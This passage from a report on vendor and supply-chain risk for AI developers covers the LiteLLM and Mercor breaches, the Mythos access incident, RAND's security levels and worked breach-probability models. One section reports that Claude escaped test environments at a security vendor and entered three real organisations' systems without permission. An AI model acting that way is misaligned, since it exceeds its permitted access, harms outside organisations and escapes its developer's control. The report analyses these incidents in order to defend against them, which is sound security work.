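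Mercor kept growing after losing Meta. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% of that came from companies that build AI models. Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor was in talks that would double its valuation.

Customers make vendors improve mainly by threatening to leave. That threat may be weak in this market, since Mercor grew by 70% despite a well-publicised breach and the loss of one of its biggest customers. But Mercor might have grown even faster without the breach, and its remaining customers may have privately demanded better security.

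The first lawsuits came within days. One, filed on 1 April, alleges that Mercor did not sufficiently monitor the open-source software it relied on. By late April, contractors had filed at least seven class actions, according to Bindley (2026) in the Wall Street Journal. No court seems to have ruled on whether Mercor was negligent. In August, Australian police brought a total of 14 charges against two men over their alleged roles in TeamPCP, as Vicens (2026) reported in *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking*.

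### Whether vendor checks could have prevented it

LiteLLM was a fourth party to Meta in this breach because it supplied Meta's vendor, Mercor. Meta could have asked Mercor for a list of the open-source software it used, but LiteLLM would have looked harmless on that list until the morning of the attack.

A waiting period would have been more useful. A company that installs new versions of outside software only after a day would not have installed these, because PyPI removed them within hours. LiteLLM now plans such a "cooldown" for the packages it uses. This works partly because other people install a new version first and notice any problem, so it would work less well if everyone waited. Mercor doesn't seem to have said how it came to install a version that was available for 40 minutes.

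The AI developers' only protection that did not depend on Mercor's security was to give Mercor less information. For example, a developer can split a project among several vendors or leave out the reasons for a task. Once the information was on Mercor's systems, the developer's own access limits could not protect it. There is no public account of what Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic had shared or what checks they had made.

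### LiteLLM's certificates and the accusations against Delve

At the time of the attack, LiteLLM's website displayed two security credentials, a SOC 2 Type II report and an ISO 27001 certificate. A SOC 2 Type II report gives an auditor's opinion on whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. TierZero says LiteLLM obtained both through Delve, a start-up that sells software for preparing such audits.

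By 19 March, five days before the attack, an anonymous writer had publicly accused Delve of producing fake evidence and writing conclusions for audit firms, which then approved them without real checks (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes allegations that conclusions were written before the audit period had ended, and that some controls were counted as effective although evidence of access reviews or logging was missing.

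Delve denies this. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says the company "does not issue compliance reports" and only provides a platform that helps customers meet the requirements. According to IANS, Delve also says that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that what the writer calls pre-filled evidence consists of standard templates.

The denial doesn't resolve the dispute, because the accusation is that the auditors were independent in name only. The auditors' working papers would be much better evidence, since they should show who tested each control and when. Delve has since left Y Combinator, the start-up investor that backed it, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*. Its departure is bad for its reputation but doesn't prove the allegations.

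Even if these claims are true, they may not explain the attack. A company preparing for SOC 2 chooses many of its own controls, and an honest auditor could have approved LiteLLM without asking whether it had pinned Trivy to a specific version. The certificate could therefore have failed in at least two ways: the evidence behind it may have been false, or it may have been accurate about controls that had little to do with this attack. A customer would need a more trustworthy auditor in the first case and more specific questions in the second.

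It also isn't known whether Mercor looked at the certificates. Programmers can install an open-source library with one command, often without telling the people who assess vendors.

LiteLLM has since worked with Vanta, a competitor of Delve, to renew its credentials, and announced the result in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*.

### The second LiteLLM compromise

After March, LiteLLM separated the steps of its release process, began replacing long-lived passwords with temporary ones, and planned to sign its releases so that users could verify where they came from. Attackers still published another malicious version on 21 October 2026.

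Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that in May LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. LiteLLM noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key. In October, an attacker used the key to get into the tool and found a token there that gave control of all LiteLLM's code repositories.

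LiteLLM's own release process then "built, signed and published" the malicious version (LiteLLM, 2026), so a customer who checked the signature would probably have found nothing wrong. Waiting a day before installing the new version would again have protected customers, because it stayed on PyPI for only about two hours.

The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the compromised version of LiteLLM. In March, TierZero put LiteLLM's total downloads at 3.4 million a day, or about 280,000 in two hours. If the rate was similar in October, roughly five out of six downloads were of other versions, probably in many cases because users had fixed the version number in advance. This estimate is rough because downloads vary with the time of day and one company can download a package thousands of times. Still, it suggests that a simple precaution by customers protected many computers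 from a compromised vendor.

Someone tested stolen cloud credentials within hours, apparently to run AI services at the victims' expense. When Martin wrote, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through this version.

The changes after March may have blocked other attempts that nobody has reported, so the October attack doesn't show that they were useless. But a customer who reassessed LiteLLM in the summer would have found much better controls than before, and might well have missed one key that should have stopped working in May.

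### OpenAI and Mixpanel

OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to track how people used its developer website. In November 2025 an attacker got into Mixpanel's systems and exported data about some OpenAI users. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists what the data may have included: names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details, referring websites and account IDs. The attacker did not get passwords, API keys, payment details or chats.

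Mixpanel detected a text-message phishing campaign on 8 November, according to its statement in Security Affairs' *OpenAI data may have been exposed after a cyberattack on analytics firm*. OpenAI says Mixpanel became aware of the intrusion on 9 November and shared the affected dataset with OpenAI on 25 November. OpenAI published its notice the next day. The notice does not give the date Mixpanel first told OpenAI about the investigation, so it isn't clear how well any breach-notification clause worked.

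The useful precaution would have been to send Mixpanel less data. Analytics can often work with a random number in place of a name and email address. OpenAI evidently sent both, but it limited the damage by keeping more sensitive data, such as chats and keys, out of the dataset.

After the Mixpanel breach, OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, started "additional and expanded security reviews" of its vendors, and raised its security requirements for all of them. This is a clear example of reverse causation. The breach led to the stricter programme, and a survey of OpenAI in 2026 would have found both. OpenAI's notice doesn't describe its earlier vendor reviews, so it doesn't show whether Mixpanel had passed one.

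### Unauthorised use of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in software. Bloomberg soon reported that people outside that group were using it too. They gained access on the day Anthropic announced the release, according to IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), which summarises the Bloomberg report.

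One member of the group was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one, and the group used that person's access. It then guessed the model's location using knowledge of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, according to Fortune (2026), which cites the same report. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", as quoted in eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026). In that statement, Anthropic did not name the vendor or say that the vendor had done anything wrong. The contractor may have misused a valid login, or the vendor's environment may have given its users more access than they needed.

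In either case, checking the vendor's paperwork would probably not have helped, because the person involved was supposed to have some access. Tighter limits on what that person could reach might have helped. If guessing an address was enough to find the model, Anthropic or its vendor was relying partly on the address staying secret.

If Bloomberg's account is right, the case also links two vendors, because the theft at Mercor made a contractor's access through the other vendor more useful. The theft did not itself give anyone access to Mythos. In the earlier formula, the breach at Mercor would have raised *a*, the chance of harm to the customer, for the other vendor. Bloomberg's account would also be the best evidence so far that Mercor lost information about its customers, though it is second-hand.

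### Incidents at a testing company

Irregular, a security company, runs environments in which AI developers test their models' hacking skills. In a typical test, the model has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found three incidents where Claude reached the internet from Irregular's environment, or while interacting with it. Claude then got into the working systems of three real organisations without permission.

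According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the three incidents involved six runs, and Irregular was conducting its own investigation. Anthropic had started its review after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reportedly involved the same testing vendor (Ofonagoro, 2026).

This is a borderline case of a vendor-caused breach. Anthropic was the customer, but the harm fell on outside organisations. Anthropic may also have lost control of its own system for a time, and a fault in a vendor's environment may have contributed.

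The incident also shows a gap in the usual vendor assessment, which covers whether outsiders can get into a vendor's systems. In this case, a customer also needed to know whether its own model could get out. A fairly easy partial test is to try to reach the internet from inside the environment before each series of runs. The published accounts don't make clear whether anyone did this.

### An attack on an AI developer's own software

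AI developers are also vendors. On 11 May 2026, researchers discovered malicious versions of more than 170 software packages, including one from the French developer Mistral AI for using its models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that LiteLLM was safe because it had never installed Mistral's package and instead sent requests directly to Mistral's service. This is a small example of the simplest way to reduce vendor risk, which is to use fewer vendors' products.

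### The cases compared

The last column covers only the step named beside it. "Unknown" means that the published accounts don't settle whether the step was in place.

| Case | What the vendor held or could reach | What was lost | Step that could have mattered | In place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Data on visitors to an OpenAI website | Names, email addresses, account details | Sending the vendor less data | Partly: chats and keys were left out, names were not |
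| Mercor, March 2026 | Training projects, contractors' records | Up to four terabytes claimed; loss of developers' secrets unconfirmed | Waiting before installing new versions; sharing less with Mercor | Unknown |
| Mythos, April 2026 | An environment connected to Anthropic's | Use of a restricted model | Access limits for contractors | Unknown; not sufficient if the reports are right |
| Mistral's package, May 2026 | Code on customers' computers | Unknown | Avoiding packages one doesn't need | Yes, at LiteLLM |
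| Irregular, disclosed July 2026 | Test environments for AI models | Control of a model during some tests | Testing whether the environment is isolated | Unknown |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Code on customers' computers | Credentials; no confirmed breach at a named customer | Revoking exposed keys | No, at LiteLLM |

The fourth column can seem more impressive than it is, because someone who knows how a breach happened can almost always name a step that would have stopped it. That step may not be the best use of a security team's time, since the next attack may take a different route. Waiting a day before installing new software would have helped in two of these cases but not in the Mixpanel breach.

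Some vendor risks arise without an attack. *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (Куликова) reports that competitors have criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers, and that its chief executive rejects the accusation that this helps those customers copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Better security at Mercor would not resolve a dispute like this, which is about what the contracts allow.

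### How much a handful of cases can show

The LiteLLM attack shows that a tampered security scanner can lead to a breach at a company two steps away. It also shows that certified vendors can be compromised, since a vendor can display respected certificates while its release passwords are easy to steal.

But the cases can't show how often vendor risk programmes prevent breaches. Suppose AI developers suffered four harmful vendor incidents in a year. Their programmes might have prevented none, or they might have prevented 36 out of 40. The public would see the same four cases either way, because a developer rarely announces that it turned down a risky vendor or that a stolen password didn't work.

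The breaches that become public are also unrepresentative. US breach notification laws usually require a company to tell the people affected when it loses sensitive personal information, such as a name together with a Social Security number, but a company that loses a training method may not have to disclose it. Losing only names and email addresses does not usually trigger these laws, but OpenAI still published a detailed notice about the minor breach at Mixpanel. The possible loss of research at Mercor was more serious for the developers, and the public knows much less about it.

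Researchers could get better evidence from the LiteLLM attacks by comparing AI companies that used LiteLLM on 24 March, including those that suffered no harm. They could ask whether each company had pinned LiteLLM to a specific version and what secrets the affected computers could reach. This would be an incident comparison like the one between Drift's customers, and it could give a rough estimate of how much such precautions reduce *a*.

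No published account of these cases reports the theft of a model's weights. The Mythos group used a model without permission, but Anthropic could still cut off their access, which it couldn't have done if they had copied the weights. The absence of a public case is only mildly reassuring. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so a developer might not notice the theft, and if it did, it might not have to tell the public.

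## What the evidence means for protecting model weights and research

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. An AI developer will probably protect its weights from vendor breaches better by reducing the number of vendors with access to them than by assessing those vendors. This conclusion rests partly on assumptions, because most evidence on TPRM concerns other kinds of loss and the main public documents from AI developers don't measure whether their vendor controls work.

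### RAND's recommendations

The most detailed public advice is in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, three of which go through suppliers: the services and equipment a developer uses, the outside code in its software, and vendors with access to information.

RAND also describes five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at level 4 also does everything in levels 1 to 3. The budgets below are upper limits for a single operation.

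| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget | Measures on suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 | Check the reputation of software before using it |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 | Review the security of vendors and suppliers |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | $1 million | Keep a software inventory; hold suppliers to the developer's own standard |
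| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state groups | $10 million | Run only approved applications; prevent third-party access |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion | Make software and hardware in-house or buy from "an extremely reliable source" |

RAND first recommends vendor reviews at the security level designed to defend against attackers with budgets of up to $10,000. To defend against states, it relies increasingly on keeping suppliers out. It also recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, which limits what any vendor could reach.

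These recommendations are based on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 experts and asked them to score how feasible each attack was, but it did not measure how much any defence reduces thefts. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed deeply about the highest levels. Some thought level 3's measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

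In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the framework to research, meaning the techniques and know-how that improve models. Their experts rated attacks through the software supply chain as feasible even for amateurs. The main defence they recommend is compartmentalisation, or dividing information so that few people know a whole method. At level 5, this includes buying from separate suppliers for separate compartments.

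### What developers and the EU code commit to

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties security to how dangerous its models could become. The most detailed passage on suppliers in the policy's published history (Anthropic, 2026) is a plan from October 2024 that Anthropic calls non-binding. Anthropic planned to scan "all incoming packages" of outside software, buy staff computers directly from vetted manufacturers, and have outside testers simulate attacks through the software supply chain. Access to model weights would be temporary and need approval from more than one person. Many of the plan's security measures were already in place.

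In May 2025, Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders" from the threats its security standard for more dangerous models had to stop. This matters for vendors because a contractor with a valid login is much like an insider. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, so the exclusion may no longer apply.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, addresses vendors mainly through controls on their staff. OpenAI screens "employees and contractors", trains them and monitors for unusual activity. It also encrypts model weights and requires several people to approve access to them. The framework contains no separate commitment to assess vendors, although OpenAI promised after the Mixpanel breach to expand its vendor reviews. OpenAI states that the framework's list of measures is incomplete, so those reviews may well be taking place.

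OpenAI writes that independent assessments, including SOC 2 audits, ISO 27001 certification and penetration tests, "validate effectiveness". A penetration test can show whether a particular attack works. Audits and certificates have the same limits here as when vendors present them to customers.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could give serious help with, for example, cyberattacks. This is RAND's level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. The extra measures may include "background checks and ID verification for personnel with sensitive access". According to a footnote, however, Google DeepMind adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not the concrete measures. Vendor review is one of level 2's concrete measures, so adopting the level does not commit the company to it.

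The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to developers of general-purpose AI that sign it. Its security measures include background checks on employees and contractors and limits on copying weights, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Signatories must tell the European Commission's AI Office how their measures meet their security goal, including how far they follow guidance such as RAND's. They must also supply any available reports from independent security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows.

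None of the three companies' documents gives a figure for how much a vendor control reduced breaches, or even how much vendor access it removed. The EU code requires companies to explain to the regulator how their security measures meet their goal, and these explanations may or may not include such figures.

The companies have good reasons to keep some details secret, since a list of vendors with access to weights would help a thief. Their vendor programmes may be much stronger than they describe. But they could publish the share of vendor access they removed in a year without naming anyone.

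### How far the general evidence transfers

Most of the evidence on TPRM concerns personal data, criminals who want money, and customers with hundreds of vendors. Protecting model weights differs in all three respects, and these differences don't all support the same conclusion.

A developer can't recall copied weights the way a company can reset a stolen password. Breach notices and response plans therefore help less, and a single theft may cause the whole loss, so the relevant measure is the chance of at least one theft rather than the expected number. Stolen weights do lose value as better models become available, though. The EU code exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is already free to download.

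Model weights can take longer to steal than customer records because they are larger. RAND notes that a frontier model's weights can take up terabytes. Copying two terabytes takes about five and a half hours at 100 megabytes a second and 23 days at one megabyte a second. The final copying of Cloudflare's support cases took just over three minutes. Limiting how fast data can leave a system could therefore give a developer time to notice a theft, though RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits work without hindering legitimate use.

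Research has no such protection, because a useful method may fit into a short document or a conversation. It is also harder to keep from vendors, because training-data companies like Mercor need some of it to do their work, whereas few vendors need a copy of the weights.

The attacker may also be a state. The criminals behind the Drift thefts seem to have moved on when Okta's address restriction blocked them, but a state that wants a particular model has a reason to keep trying. This weakens the evidence for any single control, and especially for basic certificates such as Cyber Essentials, which aren't meant to stop advanced, targeted attacks. Breach records are also a poor guide to state attacks. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

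A developer that gives only a few vendors deep access can't learn much from averages, but it can inspect each of those vendors more closely. Most of ProcessUnity's respondents said an assessment takes more than 40 hours of staff time. A developer could spend 400 hours on each of five vendors, which adds up to about one person's working year. Those inspections could be much better than the questionnaires that most of the evidence describes.

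Much of the breach data also predates a recent rise in attacks by people using AI agents. Verizon's latest figures stop in October 2025. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and said good security practice would prevent nearly all the ones it had seen. This suggests that the same controls still work, but that a yearly assessment goes out of date sooner and a forgotten login is more dangerous.

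Evidence about how security controls work applies best to protecting model weights and research. For example, neither a criminal nor a spy can use a disabled account, although a spy may find another way in. Statistical results apply least well because they depend on who the attackers were, whom they targeted and what they wanted.

### An example with five vendors

Suppose that five vendors can reach a developer's weights or core research. Each has a 2% chance a year of a compromise that reaches them, which in the earlier formula is *p* multiplied by *a*. If the vendors are independent, the chance of at least one such compromise in three years is:

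1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 26%

The exponent is five vendors times three years. If assessments cut *p* by a fifth, each vendor's yearly chance falls from 2% to 1.6%, and the three-year chance falls to 21.5%. Cutting the five vendors to two, with *p* unchanged, lowers the three-year chance to about 11%. Doing both lowers it to about 9%.

These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published real ones. They use a fairly optimistic assumption about assessments, which cut *p* by only a tenth in the earlier illustration. They also assume, optimistically, that removing three vendors' access creates no new risk. The table shows results under other assumptions.

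| Assumption | No change | Assess all five | Cut vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 26.1% | 21.5% | 11.4% |
| Assessments cut *p* by 60% | 26.1% | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| The developer can remove only one vendor | 26.1% | 21.5% | 21.5% |
| The two remaining vendors take over the others' work, and their risk doubles | 26.1% | 21.5% | 21.7% |
| One vendor that can't be removed has a 6% yearly chance and the others 1%; an assessment brings the 6% down to 1% | 26.4% | 14.0% | 19.4% |
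| Every compromise comes through one supplier that all five vendors share | 5.9% | 4.7% | 5.9% |

Assessments would have to reduce *p* by about 60% to lower the risk as much as cutting from five vendors to two. That is a lot to expect from a questionnaire, but more plausible for hands-on audits. St. James's Place reports an 80% fall in incidents. If its audits caused all of that fall and audits worked equally well here, the three-year chance would be about 6%, though the attackers it faced were probably not states.

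The fifth row is the best case for assessment. If one essential vendor carries most of the risk, fixing that vendor's weakness reduces the risk much more than removing the safer vendors. But this depends on the assessors finding the right weakness and the vendor fixing it.

In the last row, cutting vendors does not reduce the risk, because an attacker who compromises the shared supplier can get in through any vendor that remains. This is an extreme version of a real problem, since many AI companies use the same software libraries. Asking vendors which suppliers they depend on could reveal the ones they share.

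If AI-assisted attacks doubled every vendor's risk to 4%, the three figures in the first row would become 46%, 39% and 22%. Their order would stay the same, but both measures would become more valuable.

A determined attacker changes the calculation more. Suppose that a state tries each of the five vendors in turn, with a 20% chance of reaching the weights each time. Its overall chance of success is 67%, which falls to 58% if assessments cut each chance by a fifth, or to 36% if there are only two vendors. If the state can also try the developer's own staff, with a 30% chance of success, the totals become 77%, 71% and 55%. Removing vendors still helps more than assessing them, but either measure reduces the developer's overall risk by less than it reduces the risk from vendors.

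For research, using more vendors is sometimes safer. Suppose one vendor knows a complete training method and has a 2% chance a year of leaking it. If the developer splits the method between three vendors with the same risk, the chance that at least one part leaks rises to about 6%, but the chance that all three leak in the same year is less than one in 100,000 if the breaches are independent. Splitting the method is worthwhile if each part is of little use alone, but it roughly triples the risk if any one part gives the idea away.

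### The case for keeping vendor assessment

A developer can't remove access it doesn't know about. Suppose the developer in the example has given eight vendors access but listed only five. The true three-year chance is then 38%. If the developer cuts the listed vendors from five to two, five vendors still have access, so the chance falls only to 26%, not to the 11% that the developer believes.

Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) divides the material to protect into seven parts: training data, testing data, models, model architectures, model weights, and the APIs and SDKs through which other programs use the models. A vendor inventory should record which of these each vendor can read, copy or change. That would be much more useful than an overall rating of high, medium or low risk.

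Some access also can't be removed. A developer that rents computers from a cloud company has to trust that company to some extent, and nearly every developer buys chips from someone else. Regulation can also lead developers to grant access. Under the EU code, a developer has to explain why if no independent outside evaluator took part in testing a model, and some evaluators need deep access to do the job well. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) address this problem in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for RUSI, a British defence think tank.

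A developer can limit what each account does for these vendors, but it also needs to know whether the vendor is competent. Governments recommend asking vendors directly. The US National Security Agency and its allies intend their guidance on AI supply chains to inform questions and requirements for vendors, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*. The advice is sensible, but a recommendation isn't evidence of how much risk the questions remove.

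### The case against relying on it

An assessment describes a vendor on a single day and mostly covers weaknesses the vendor knows about. A state that has already broken in will try to stay hidden, so the vendor can answer every question honestly and still be wrong. The forgotten key at LiteLLM shows that this can also happen when no state is involved.

Developers can also grant more access because vendors have passed an assessment. If assessments in the example cut each vendor's risk by a fifth, but the developer then feels confident enough to let in a sixth vendor, the three-year chance of a breach is 25%, and nearly all of the benefit is lost. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

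Vendor reviews also take staff time, and reviewing a vendor that has no route to the weights does nothing to protect them. A developer's best engineers should work on the few vendors that do have a route, and should ask whether each one needs its access before asking how well it protects that access.

### What a developer could record

A developer can't judge its programme by whether anyone has stolen its weights. In the example, the chance of three years without a theft is 74% with five vendors and 89% with two. A clean record is only 1.2 times as likely with two vendors as with five, and the developer may not notice a theft. It needs indicators that change more often.

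| Measure | How to record it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor access removed | Count the accounts, tokens and connections that lead to weights or core research, every quarter | The count falls while the remaining accounts gain wider permissions |
| Findings fixed | Share of serious weaknesses that the vendor fixed and someone else retested | Assessors look for weaknesses that are easy to fix |
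| Time to revoke access | In a drill, time from the decision until every login and token of one vendor stops working | The drill covers only the accounts on the list |
| Vendor incidents that did and did not reach the developer | Log every known incident at a vendor, whether the attackers tried the developer, and what stopped them | Better monitoring makes the count rise |

All four are more informative if the developer starts before it changes anything. Otherwise it will have no earlier figures to compare with.

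A developer should be able to revoke a vendor's access faster than a thief can copy the data. If copying the weights takes five hours, a developer that needs two days to cut off a vendor can't interrupt the theft. Copying a research document may take only seconds, so quick revocation is mostly useful before an attacker reaches it. Revocation drills should also include old tokens like the one that exposed Zscaler.

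Records of incidents that did not reach the developer are the most neglected of these, but they are needed to estimate *a*. Suppose that a developer with 300 vendors learns of 18 vendor incidents in three years, one of which reached its systems. The estimate of *a* is 1 in 18, or about 6%. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 27%, but the developer could not make it at all without records of the other 17 incidents. The developer should also calculate *a* separately for vendors with deep access, because an average over 300 vendors is a poor guide to the five that matter most.

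Keeping such a log would be little extra work for developers that have signed the EU code. They already have to document the chain of events and root cause of serious incidents involving their models, and a near miss can be a reason to update their report to the AI Office.

Instead of waiting for real incidents, developers could give testers one vendor's login, without warning the staff who monitor the systems, and see whether the testers can reach a dummy file stored alongside the weights. RAND's recommendations for level 4 include regular attempts to extract weights, and Anthropic's 2024 plan included simulated supply-chain attacks. If testers reached the file from six of ten vendor accounts one year and from one of ten the next, that would be fairly good evidence that *a* had decreased for attackers about as skilled as the testers, though a state's attackers may be better.
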